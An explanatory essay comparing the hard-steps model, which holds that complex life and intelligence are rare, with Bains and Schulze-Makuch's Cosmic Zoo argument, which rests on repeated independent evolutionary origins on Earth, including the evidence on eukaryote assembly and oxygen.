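# The Cosmic Zoo objection to the claim that complex life is rare

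## Why hard-steps modellers think complex life is rare

Hard-steps modellers think plants, animals and intelligent beings are rare because their evolution needed several transitions that were each unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable. William Bains and Dirk Schulze-Makuch raise the Cosmic Zoo objection to this model. They argue that most of those transitions happened several times independently on Earth, so complex life should arise almost wherever life begins and has enough time.

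The rarity case came first. It began when a physicist noticed that two timescales with no obvious connection were surprisingly close.

### Carter's coincidence

Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, roughly 4 to 5 billion years, with the time the Sun spends steadily burning hydrogen, about 10 billion years. He took the second figure as the limit on how long Earth could stay habitable. Humans therefore appeared about halfway through that period. The time evolution takes depends on the complexity of living things, while the lifetime of a star depends on the weakness of gravity, so one could easily have been a thousand times longer than the other.

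Carter then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if conditions on a planet like Earth stayed good forever. If it took far less than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared while the Sun was young, and he could think of no particular reason for a long delay. (Later critics have offered one, the slow geological preparation of the planet.) An average close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence, which he set aside as a last resort. That left the possibility that intelligence normally takes far longer than the time available, in which case most planets never produce it. Any observers must live on one of the exceptions, and there is no reason to expect a more extreme exception than necessary, so a good part of their star's life should already be over, as it is for the Sun. Carter inferred that civilisations like ours "are likely to be exceedingly rare".

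The reasoning relies on a selection effect, which he illustrated with a barn that is losing wheat. If a trap too small to hold a rat catches a mouse, the catch is not evidence that mice rather than rats are to blame. In the same way, observers like us will always find that life arose on their planet, whether life is common or nearly unique, so they cannot infer from that fact alone how common it is. They can still learn something from the date at which they arose.

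### The model

A step counts as hard when its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Carter (2007) explained this with dice in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen. Easy steps happen early enough that the model can ignore them.

Suppose that intelligence needs *n* hard steps in a fixed order, and that each, once the previous one is done, has a small constant probability λ of happening per unit of time. Over a time *t* much shorter than the expected wait, the chance of a single step is about λ*t*. For the whole chain,

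P(all *n* steps done by time *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

So the chance grows as *t*ⁿ. Now keep only the rare planets on which the chain finishes within the habitable lifetime *T*. Among those, the fraction that has finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. The rates have cancelled out. The average date of step *m* on these planets is

*m* × *T* / (*n* + 1),

which means that the steps are evenly spaced on average, and that the stretch between the last step and the end of habitability is as long as the gaps between steps.

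When every step is completed in the limited time available, a very hard step takes no longer on average than a moderately hard one. *The Great Filter* (Robin Hanson, 1998) illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar almost always fails. When all five locks do open within the hour, the first two take about their usual time, averaging 0.0096 and 0.075 hours. The third averages 0.20 hours, and the fourth and fifth average 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder. The time left over also averages 0.24 hours.

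This result implies that the dates cannot be used to estimate how hard the steps were. The number of hard steps is thus a poor guide to how rare intelligence is. Carter pointed out that ten steps, each with a wait a hundred times the available time, would leave about one chance in 10²⁰ of completing them all and probably make humanity unique in the visible universe. But a single step with a wait ten billion times the available time would be enough to make humanity unique in the galaxy.

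### How many steps, and how long Earth has left

If humans are the last of *n* hard steps in a total time *T*, the expected time elapsed is *nT*/(*n* + 1) and the expected time left is *T*/(*n* + 1). Dividing the time elapsed by the time left gives *n*. With about 5 billion years behind us and 5 billion ahead, *n* is about 1. Carter allowed one or two hard steps. The chance of finishing *n* steps by the halfway point is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for two steps and 1 in 32 for five.

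However, the Sun will make Earth hostile to complex life long before it runs out of hydrogen. As the Sun brightens, Earth's surface warms, and warmer rock weathers faster, drawing carbon dioxide out of the air until plants have too little to survive. In 1992 the climate modellers Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that this would happen in about 0.9 billion years, and most later estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion. With 4.4 billion years elapsed and 1 billion left, *n* comes to 4 or 5. Carter accepted the revision in 2007 and cut the habitable lifetime to about 6 billion years. He gave a range of four to eight hard steps and thought five or six fit best.

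The figure has since changed again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent data suggesting that weathering responds to temperature much more weakly than older models assumed. In their simulations, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and for a while rises, and land plants survive until the heat kills them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. At the top of that range, *n* is 4.4/1.86, or about 2.4. The extension depends partly on the assumption that plants can live at up to 65 °C, a limit taken from a grass that survives such heat with the help of a virus-infected fungus. They also could not rule out that a shortage of carbon dioxide will kill plants first, since one recent study of clays still points to weathering that depends strongly on temperature. Still, "four or five hard steps" now looks less secure, and two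 or three is a reasonable reading of the newer climate work.

Even if we knew when Earth's habitability will end, the estimated number of steps would still rest on one planet. With 1 billion years left, a one-step model gives a chance of about 19 percent of arriving as late as humans did, which is too high to rule that model out, while the geophysicist David Waltham calculated that up to twelve steps stay within a 95 percent confidence interval. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, let the position of humans in the sequence vary, and their preferred number goes *up* with the time remaining, from five steps if habitability ends in 1 billion years to six if it ends in 2 billion. Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gets three to six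 steps from the standard formula, and two or three once he allows for delays between steps.

### Which steps

The formula gives the number of steps but doesn't identify them. To do that, modellers apply a few criteria to the history of life. A hard step has to be essential to the evolution of intelligence and improbable in the time available. Since nobody can measure the improbability directly, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that a candidate must have happened only once. Watson explains that one occurrence was necessary for us to be here, but a second would be an enormous coincidence. Barrow and Tipler recognised that a trait might look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. They therefore also required that many genes code for it, reasoning that such a trait would leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that lost it. Hanson and Watson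 later added that the candidates should be roughly evenly spaced in time.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, who doubt that there were any hard steps at all, surveyed the published lists and found five candidates to be the most popular:

- the origin of life, with the earliest evidence between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years old;
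- oxygenic photosynthesis, which splits water and releases oxygen, and which had probably evolved by 2.9 billion years ago;
- eukaryotes, the complex cells with a nucleus from which plants, animals and fungi descend, present by 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago;
- animal multicellularity, somewhere around 0.8 to 0.6 billion years ago;
- *Homo sapiens*.

The gaps between these five average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two to three times as long as the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the model and helps explain its popularity.

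The fit is a weak test, though, because the predicted dates scatter widely around their averages and some of the real dates are poorly known. Life may have appeared anywhere from 36 million to 800 million years after Earth became habitable. Graham and colleagues checked whether dates in this range are consistent with the origin of life being the first hard step. In a model with five steps and 1 billion years of habitability left, no date in the range would be surprising at the usual 5 percent level. With two steps and 1.86 billion years left, only an origin within about the first 79 million years would be surprising.

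### From dates to odds

Counting steps assumes that some were hard. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the list of transitions as the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence, then used their dates to estimate their rates. In one of their central runs, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the first three transitions occur 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago, intelligence appears now, and Earth stays habitable for complex life for another billion years.

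For any set of average waiting times, the model gives a probability of seeing those dates. Modellers divide it by the probability that all the transitions finish within Earth's habitable lifetime, because we could not observe the dates unless they had. After this correction, the dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, since a transition that took a billion years probably did not have an average wait of a few million. They are never decisive evidence against long waits, because the corrected likelihood levels off at a positive constant as the average waits grow. This constant is *n*!/*T*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of transitions and *T* is the habitable lifetime, so an average wait of a trillion years fits the fossil record as well as one of a trillion trillion.

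Beliefs about very slow rates must therefore come from the prior, which is how plausible one judges each rate before looking at the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a log-uniform prior, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. The table shows how much weight falls on rates that would give an Earth-like planet a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time, and how much falls on rates that would give it a better than 1 in 10²⁴ chance, roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

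| Transitions in the model | Chance above 1%: before → after the dates | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴: before → after the dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.22% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 71% → 11% |

The first column is more trustworthy than the second because its result depends largely on the dates and holds under fairly large changes to the prior. The four-transition model would put even 10 percent of the weight on a better than 1 percent chance only if every average wait were capped at about 63 billion years. The modellers think such caps are unreasonably low. If a transition needs *N* particular yes-or-no elements to come together at once, its rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ, so a hundred such elements would slow it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Biologists disagree about whether any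 real transition was like that.

The second column depends far more on the ceiling. If the ceiling had been a trillion years, the same formulas could not have produced odds worse than about 3 in 100 billion for four transitions, and the calculation would have ruled out the possibility that humanity is alone in the observable universe because these transitions are so unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that only the prior determines how seriously to take extremely long waits.

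The result also depends on which transitions are included. Each one added brings its own prior, which lowers the odds before any fossil evidence is considered. Sex may not belong on the list, since it may have arisen together with eukaryotes. Uncertain dates weaken the result further. One run included only life and eukaryotes, and allowed life to appear 0 to 900 million years after the start and eukaryotes to take another 800 to 2,800 million years. In that run, 16 percent of the weight fell on a chance better than 1 percent.

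The model also assumes that each rate stays constant. When the authors barred the later transitions until oxygen levels were high enough, fast rates gained weight, but more than 60 percent of the weight still fell on rates that implied odds below 1 in 10¹². The result is more sensitive to how we interpret our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply, the result reverses and intelligence becomes likely. The authors set that assumption aside because it also supports almost any theory that posits enough observers, however bizarre.

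A second independent origin of a transition would matter most, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition, whatever the prior. Multicellularity in general is missing from their list because it arose independently more than 40 times. Bains and Schulze-Makuch argue that most of the other innovations could also have arisen by many paths.

### The Great Filter

The improbability of these steps contributes to what Hanson called the Great Filter. He observed that nothing in the visible universe looks colonised or rebuilt by an advanced civilisation, and inferred that dead matter very rarely gives rise to a visibly expanding civilisation. The Great Filter is whatever makes this so rare. It is a combined improbability, so no single step has to account for it. In one of Hanson's sketches, the filter consists of eleven steps: about nine hard biological ones, the right planet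 around the right star, and a civilisation's survival of its early period. If each step cuts the odds by a factor of a hundred on average, the chance of passing all eleven is one in 10²².

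## Why Bains and Schulze-Makuch think complex life is near-inevitable

In *The Cosmic Zoo* (2016), the biochemist William Bains and the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch list the main innovations on the path from microbes to humans and ask how many times each one evolved. By their count, most evolved repeatedly, so they expect a "cosmic zoo" of complex life if life begins easily, and a nearly empty universe if it hardly ever begins. By complex life they mean organisms like plants, animals and fungi, so their claim is narrower than the one Carter denied, which was about civilisations.

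Bains and Schulze-Makuch expanded their 2016 paper into a popular book, *The Cosmic Zoo* (2017), which adds chapters on sex, the Great Filter and testing the hypothesis.

The name "Cosmic Zoo" is easy to confuse with the "zoo hypothesis", the idea that aliens are observing us and choose not to make contact. The Cosmic Zoo hypothesis doesn't require aliens to be watching us or hiding. Schulze-Makuch has also written about the zoo hypothesis, in a paper with Ian Crawford discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024).

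### Counting functions

How a particular organ evolved depends on accidents that nobody can fully reconstruct, so Bains and Schulze-Makuch set the mechanism aside and count how often the function appeared. The vertebrate eye is one specific structure, but eyes that form images evolved at least ten times. They compare this approach to estimating a coin's chance of heads by watching many flips, which doesn't require the details of speed, spin and air resistance needed to predict a single flip. Schulze-Makuch makes the same point about music in Air & Space's *Cosmic Zoo Hypothesis*, where he writes that there was only one Mozart but plenty of other composers.

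The classification they use comes from an earlier paper of theirs, from 2015, *Mechanisms of Evolutionary Innovation Point to Genetic Control Logic*. It has three models, which differ in the part chance plays and in the pattern of repetition they predict:

- A Critical Path innovation follows reliably once its preconditions exist. The wait may still be very long, for example if oxygen has to build up in the air first. The innovation should appear wherever the preconditions hold, and separate lineages should reach it in similar ways.
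- A Random Walk innovation needs one very improbable event, or a series of improbable events in a fixed order. It may never happen, and nobody should expect it twice. This is the nearest thing in their scheme to a hard step.
- A Many Paths innovation also needs several chance events, but many different combinations will do. It should happen repeatedly, by different mechanisms.

The more routes lead to a function, the sooner it is likely to evolve. Suppose a thousand separate routes lead to the same function, and each would take 100 billion years on average. Any given route will probably never be completed on a planet like Earth, but the function will appear after about 100 million years on average.

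A likely innovation may still appear only once if the first organisms to acquire it prevent it from evolving again, usually by filling the niche that later ones would need. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder". A single origin is therefore consistent with both a Random Walk and a pulled-up ladder, and we cannot tell which occurred by counting origins.

### What a second origin tells us

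Hard-steps modellers agree that a hard step should almost never repeat. To see how rarely, take a step whose expected wait is ten times the available window, with a constant chance of happening throughout. The expected number of occurrences in the window is 0.1, and the Poisson formula gives

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

P(at least two) = 1 − 1.1 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5%

Because of Carter's selection effect, we could only find ourselves on a planet where the step happened at least once, so the fair comparison is among such planets. If the expected wait for the step is ten times the time available, the step happens again on about 5 percent of them, and that falls to 0.05 percent if the expected wait is a thousand times the time available.

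A single origin is much weaker evidence. An easier step, whose expected wait equals the window, would happen exactly once in 58 percent of the cases where it happens at all, against 95 percent for that harder step. One origin therefore favours the harder step by less than two to one, while two or more favour the easier step by more than eight to one.

All of this assumes independent trials, but lineages on one planet are not fully independent. Eyes evolved separately ten or more times, always in animals that had inherited light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor. This shows that eyes evolve easily in animals with those proteins, but not how hard it was for such animals to evolve. One hard early step could make a series of later steps easy.

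The journal published the referees' reports with the paper, and one of the three anonymous referees recommended rejection. That referee argued that historical events are contingent, so we can learn nothing from them about the probability of a similar event elsewhere. Bains and Schulze-Makuch replied that no two throws of a die follow the same path through the air, but we can still estimate the chance of a six by watching the throws, because only the result matters. The referee's claim does seem too strong, since even Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that a second independent origin would rule out extremely long waits. But Earth's lineages did not each start afresh, as throws of a die do.

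### Spreading upwards from the minimum

Their second argument comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who called it "diffusion from the wall". Life requires some minimum complexity, and the first organisms were presumably close to it. Their descendants could stay as they were or become more complex, but had little room to become simpler. So even if evolution has no general preference for complexity, the most complex organisms alive will tend to become more complex over time. Most organisms can stay simple meanwhile, and most have. Bacteria and archaea (the other large group of cells without a nucleus) still make up about half the biosphere by mass.

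This explains why the upper limit should rise but not how fast. On another planet, the most complex organism after five billion years might be an unusually elaborate bacterium. The argument therefore depends mostly on the counts.

### The verdicts

| Innovation | Independent origins, by their count | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of life | One known | Undecided |
| Capturing energy from light | At least two, arguably four | Many Paths |
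| Oxygenic photosynthesis | One | Probably Many Paths, then a pulled-up ladder; possibly a Random Walk |
| Endosymbiosis and internal cell structure | Many | Many Paths |
| Mechanisms of eukaryotic gene control | Many | Many Paths |
| "Default off" genes | One | Unclear |
| Obligate multicellularity | Many | Many Paths |
| Large, complex organisms | Several | Many Paths |
| Imaging vision | At least ten | Many Paths |
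| Intelligence | Several | Many Paths |
| Technology | One | Undecided |

The ability to capture light has evolved at least twice. Chlorophyll evolved only once, and the bacteria that have it probably shared the genes among themselves. But many marine microbes use a chemically unrelated system, in which the pigment retinal absorbs light and drives protons across a membrane, creating a voltage that powers the cell's chemistry. Two other possible origins are less certain: melanin in some fungi, which captures energy very inefficiently, and carotenoid pigments in the pea aphid. Ferguson's university press release, *If life can make it here, it can make it anywhere*, gave the number of origins as four without the qualifier "arguably".

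The number of origins also depends on how broadly one defines photosynthesis. Two origins look secure if it means getting useful energy from light, but the well-established cases of organisms living on light and carbon dioxide, as plants do, all use chlorophyll. The retinal system in its present form yields only about 300 millivolts, too little to split water, and one of the most familiar bacteria with this system seems to use light to supplement its food.

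Oxygenic photosynthesis is harder for Bains and Schulze-Makuch to account for, because every organism that does it uses the same machinery to split water. The cell has to take four electrons from two water molecules to make one oxygen molecule, couple two light-driven systems with very different electrical potentials, and protect parts that oxygen would destroy. They look for signs that these steps were easy, but admit that doing so undermines their own method. They favour a "pulled-up ladder" explanation, in which the first success blocks later ones. Earlier photosynthesisers depended on scarce substances such as sulphide or dissolved iron, so the first organism to use water instead could spread almost everywhere and leave no opening for a second.

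Bains and Schulze-Makuch point out that oxygenic photosynthesisers use the least energy-efficient of the six known pathways for fixing carbon dioxide. This suggests that these organisms succeeded because they evolved first, not because they were especially well designed. However, an inefficient carbon pathway is little evidence of how hard it was to evolve water splitting, which involves different chemistry. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call the argument weak and accept that oxygenic photosynthesis may be "a critical, improbable step on the path to complex life".

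Complex (eukaryotic) cells got their mitochondria, which supply most of their energy, through endosymbiosis, in which a bacterium came to live permanently inside another cell. Blackstone, a biologist whom the paper cites, thought that genetic conflict between the two partners might have made this a one-time event. Bains and Schulze-Makuch answer that endosymbiosis is common. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria live in plant roots, algae live inside corals, and 10 to 15 percent of insects rely on bacteria inside them for nutrients. Bacteria can also have internal compartments, and one giant bacterium has internal tubules so elaborate that biologists first took it for a protozoan.

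A hostile referee objected that other cases of endosymbiosis don't show whether the one that led to eukaryotes was probable. Bains and Schulze-Makuch replied, "If endosymbiosis is common, then it is probable." That is true of endosymbiosis in general, but in most of their examples the host is already a eukaryote, the kind of cell whose origin needs explaining. They also cite several cases of bacteria living inside other bacteria, which are more relevant, but none of these is known to have produced anything like a eukaryote.

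Bains and Schulze-Makuch think gene control, rather than endosymbiosis or internal structure, explains why no bacterium has become as complex as a worm. A bacterial gene is generally active unless something represses it, whereas eukaryotes pack their DNA with proteins that keep genes silent until the cell switches them on.

The default state of genes matters because a complex body needs many types of cell, each using a different selection of genes. A lineage that added a new set of genes to a "default on" genome would also need a way to keep all the other genes off while the new set was in use. In a "default off" genome, they are already off. The individual control mechanisms evolved many times with different chemistry, but Bains and Schulze-Makuch describe the default itself as the key and *unique* transition, and say it is unclear whether it was a Random Walk or a Many Paths event.

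The same referee thought this was an oversimplification and pointed to DNA methylation, a chemical tag that helps silence genes and works very differently in plants, fungi and animals. The authors answered that they meant the packaging of DNA as a whole, of which methylation is only one part.

Bains, Borriello and Schulze-Makuch later used simulations to study when "default off" would evolve, in *Evolution of default genetic control mechanisms* (2021). They simulated populations of five organisms with 25 to 100 genes each, in 118 runs that averaged 1.4 million generations. "Default off" tended to evolve when the organisms used only a small fraction of their genes at once. This suggests why natural selection might have favoured it before there were any complex bodies to benefit. But more complex genomes tended to evolve "default on", which surprised the researchers. The number of genes in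 each run was fixed, so they could not use the model to test their main idea, that "default off" makes it easier to accumulate new genes. They call the work preliminary, and it does not show how likely the original switch was.

From obligate multicellularity onward, Bains and Schulze-Makuch treat complexity mostly as a matter of time. Obligate multicellularity means that cells specialise and cooperate, and that the organism cannot go back to living as single cells. The number of origins is a bit unclear, because they write in the introduction that only three groups of eukaryotes evolved "true multicellularity" but later name seven branches with multicellular members. Even three origins would be enough to suggest that the step is not hard. If its expected wait were ten times the time available, three or more origins would occur in only about 1 in 600 of the cases where it happened at all.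 The family of baker's yeast includes single-celled species, a multicellular one and one that switches between the two. But all the origins they count are in eukaryotes, so they show only that multicellularity is easy for eukaryotes.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch argue that large, complex animals were highly likely to evolve within one or two billion years of the first photosynthesis, whether oxygen or genetics was the limiting factor. Nerves, striated muscle, body segments and flight all evolved more than once among animals. Land plants separately evolved transport tissues, elaborate reproductive organs and rapid electrical signalling, and Bains and Schulze-Makuch consider their development more complex than that of sponges.

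Bains and Schulze-Makuch go much further, arguing that if there had been no animals, plants or some other lineage could eventually have evolved blood, muscles and brains. On their account, no plant did because early animals had already taken the role of moving predator and kept other lineages out of it. They expect that this "will not convince some", which is understandable. Elsewhere they can point to actual cases of repeated evolution, but here they have to explain why there are none.

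Snyder-Beattie and colleagues counted sex as a transition, but Bains and Schulze-Makuch leave it off their list. They regard it as one of several ways to renew a genome, and note that bdelloid rotifers, a group of microscopic animals, have survived without it for about 60 million years. The rotifers show that complex animals can survive without sex, but because they descend from sexual ancestors, they don't show that complex animals could have arisen without it.

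Intelligence, which the paper defines as using experience to anticipate the future, is one of the better examples of independent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates both learn to use tools, but their nervous systems are organized differently, with about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons in its arms. Technology, meaning designed and taught tools that draw on external power, has appeared only in humans. Other species of *Homo* made tools and probably controlled fire, but if technology grew out of abilities they shared with us, they are not independent examples. Bains and Schulze-Makuch think a Random Walk is much less likely here but cannot exclude it, and they accept that technological species may be rare.

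### How many exceptions?

Bains and Schulze-Makuch's list of exceptions varies. In their reply to the referee, they named four transitions that "cannot be well classified": the origin of life, technological intelligence and, to a smaller degree, oxygenic photosynthesis and eukaryotic gene architecture. In the paper's closing discussion, they name the first three and leave out the fourth, even though their section on gene architecture had called the probability of "default off" unclear. The publisher's description of their book mentions only the origin of life and technology.

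The omission matters because, according to the paper, complex bodies *required* "default off" genes. If that switch was a Random Walk, most planets with life would never get beyond microbes and simple eukaryote-like cells, however often multicellularity evolved afterwards on Earth. The same would be true if oxygenic photosynthesis was a Random Walk and complex animals need an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Bains and Schulze-Makuch are nevertheless "confident" of finding animal-like life wherever life has arisen and has enough energy. In the book's *How to Test the Cosmic Zoo Hypothesis*, Schulze-Makuch and Bains (2017) expect such a planet to produce "intelligent animals capable of tool use in its forests and kelp beds", provided it stays habitable for long enough.

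The referee had also complained that the classification was hardly falsifiable and guaranteed the desired conclusions. Bains and Schulze-Makuch pointed to their four unclassified transitions as proof that it did not. That partly answers the complaint, but the classification still makes it hard for any evidence from Earth to count against the hypothesis, because many origins support it and a single origin is compatible with it. A second biosphere would be a real test, but Marina Barcenilla, who reviewed the book for the Astrobiology Society (2019), notes that the authors say the hypothesis cannot be tested yet.

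Another referee, who liked the paper, worried that asteroid impacts or a planet-wide freeze could permanently set evolution back. Bains and Schulze-Makuch write in the published version that plants and animals recovered from the mass extinctions of the last 540 million years within about 5 to 20 million years, with no overall loss of complexity. But Carter's selection effect applies here, because observers will find themselves on a planet that recovered whether or not most planets with life do.

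Bains and Schulze-Makuch suggest that complex life could take 1 to 10 billion years to evolve. They give Earth 10 billion years for this, a figure Carter later cut to about 6 billion. At the slow end of their range, even a process certain to succeed eventually would usually take too long.

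## Where the views part: steps that happened once, and their timing

Hard-steps modellers can accept most of the repeated origins that Bains and Schulze-Makuch count, because they do not think those innovations were hard. Watson leaves complex multicellularity off his list because it evolved several times among eukaryotes. He keeps oxygenic photosynthesis, the combination of traits that separates humans from their closest animal relatives, and probably the origin of eukaryotes. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

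The two views disagree about a few transitions, but a single very unlikely one would be enough to make complex life rare, because the whole path can't be more likely than its least likely step.

Steps that happened repeatedly within eukaryotes also aren't evidence of how hard it was for eukaryotes to evolve. These repeats are consistent with eukaryotes arising on half of all planets with bacteria, or on one in a trillion.

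The count also depends on how broadly one describes an innovation. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith argued that *animal* multicellularity was particularly hard to evolve. Animals have many more cell types than plants or algae, and their cells can swallow other cells, which the walled cells of plants and fungi cannot do. If that ability defines the step, plants and fungi are not further examples of it.

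Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose replacing the usual list with just two main obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language, much like the two candidates Carter first suggested. They argue that a code is useless without machinery to read it, but genes specify the machinery that reads them, so the two had to become established together. Their game-theoretic analysis suggests that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. This conjecture offers a reason the steps would be hard but does not estimate how often they succeed. Counting independent origins cannot test the claim about the genetic code either, because all known life inherited its code from a common ancestor.

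### Other reasons a step may look unique

Mills and colleagues argue that a step may look unique because the evidence of other origins has disappeared. They draw on the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who in 2006 compared 23 innovations usually considered unique, including sex and the genetic code, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. Vermeij also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, and found that 50 to 75 percent of those with a fossil record had five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace, so after a billion years an innovation that evolved many times could look as if it had evolved once.

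However, later innovations had more lineages in which to evolve, and those lineages already shared many of the necessary parts. Early innovations might therefore look unique because they really were harder to evolve.

The amoeba *Paulinella* is a more concrete example of a supposedly unique event that happened more than once. Biologists widely believed that only one lineage had turned a free-living cyanobacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organelle, more than a billion years ago. That lineage now includes over 500,000 species of land plants. *Paulinella* did the same with a different cyanobacterium, by most estimates around 100 million years ago. Mills and colleagues knew of only three photosynthetic species, and *Paulinella acadia sp. nov., a New Photosynthetic Species* has since described another. If this small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would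 almost certainly not have recognised it as a second origin.

More cases have turned up since. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a former cyanobacterium that supplies it with nitrogen, divides in step with its host and imports many proteins that the host's genes encode. *Living together*, a 2026 review, counts it as a true organelle, the "nitroplast", and the fourth after mitochondria and the two photosynthetic ones. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* calls it only "organelle-like" and notes that no genes seem to have moved from it to the host's nucleus. The same paper puts the nitroplast at about 100 million years old and a similar partnership in the diatom *Epithemia* at under 35 million.

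Three such partnerships in roughly the last 200 million years suggest that there were many earlier ones whose descendants died out. But the hosts were already eukaryotes, as in most of Bains and Schulze-Makuch's examples of endosymbiosis. The partners were all cyanobacteria, whose ancestors had evolved oxygenic photosynthesis long before, so these cases are not second origins of oxygenic photosynthesis either.

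A step may also look unique because the first lineage to take it blocked the others. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled this for the two known systems that capture energy from light. Chlorophyll systems are bulky but typically pump two to four protons across a membrane per photon absorbed. Retinal systems pump only one, but each uses a single small protein, so a cell can make many of them with few resources. In the model, chlorophyll works better in dim light and retinal in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, far below full tropical sunlight. A newly evolved third system would start out inefficient and lose to one or the other at every light level.

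Burnetti and colleagues think retinal came first but did not block chlorophyll, because even a crude chlorophyll system could also help turn carbon dioxide into living matter, which retinal cannot do. They suggest that first arrivals blocking later ones might also explain why life and eukaryotes each arose only once, but they did not model either case.

If the first success always blocks another, every planet that takes the step takes it exactly once, however easy or hard the step is. A single origin is then no evidence that the step is hard, although it is slight evidence when the trials are independent. That still does not make the step probable. Mills and colleagues have shown that a single origin is not enough to establish that a step is improbable, but the lost or blocked second origins of oxygenic photosynthesis and eukaryotes remain hypothetical.

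### How eukaryotes were assembled

Even hard-steps modellers disagree about whether the origin of eukaryotes was a hard step. Watson notes that eukaryotes appeared comparatively soon after oxygen built up in the air, so they might have been a near-inevitable result of the new conditions. He thinks an agreed account of their origin would help settle the question, but there isn't one.

In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) tried to establish the order in which eukaryotic features arose. Many of the genes behind these features originated when an older gene was copied and the copies took on different jobs. The researchers dated such duplications in 135 gene trees, using a molecular clock that converts genetic differences into time. They concluded that the archaeal host developed an internal skeleton, internal membranes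 and at least the beginnings of a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, then acquired the mitochondrion around 2.2 billion years ago. They dated the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago.

On this account, eukaryotes developed over more than a billion years, and the merger with a bacterium came late in that process. That makes it harder to think of their origin as a single freak accident, but the whole process could still be unlikely, because a long series of small changes can include an improbable one.

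Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, doubts the dates. Unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, its host had not evolved alongside oxygen, so taking the bacterium in would have exposed the host's DNA to damaging by-products of oxygen. The resulting burst of mutations could make a molecular clock overestimate how much time had passed. He also asks what happened to the complex cells that supposedly lived for so long without mitochondria, since every surviving lineage of complex cells has had mitochondria at some point. The host's closest living relatives that biologists have grown in the laboratory have no visible organelle-like structures.

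Evidence of those missing cells may also have been lost, or the cells may never have existed. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, from October 2026, also supports a late mitochondrion, based on branch lengths in gene trees. But branch lengths also measure genetic change, so a burst of mutations could distort that result too.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that the long delay Carter could not explain occurred because there was too little oxygen for most of Earth's history.

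| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough | Share of Earth's history already over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier | Up to 52% |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not before about 2.2 billion years ago | At least about 52% |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 0.4 billion years ago | About 91% |
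| Open fires, and industry based on them | About 88% | About 0.4 billion years ago | About 91% |

On this view, humans arrived late because Earth became fit for them late. The figure for human oxygen needs is the most persuasive, since it comes from the highest permanent settlements and is far above early oxygen levels. The case for animals is weaker because, by some estimates, there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. If Kay and colleagues are right, much of the assembly of eukaryotes also happened before oxygen built up, so a lack of oxygen cannot have delayed the early stages.

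Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two candidates, the origin of life and oxygenic photosynthesis, because life began without oxygen and oxygenic photosynthesis produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesisers may have had to wait for the oceans to cool, because some evidence puts early seas above 70 °C, about the limit for modern cyanobacteria. But many climate modellers think those seas were between 0 and 40 °C. If oxygenic photosynthesis was itself a hard step, explaining the timing of later steps by the wait for oxygen would still rely on a lucky event.

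Mills and colleagues also accept that geology could make complex life rare. On a planet with a different mass or composition, rocks and volcanic gases might consume oxygen as fast as organisms produced it, so that it never built up.

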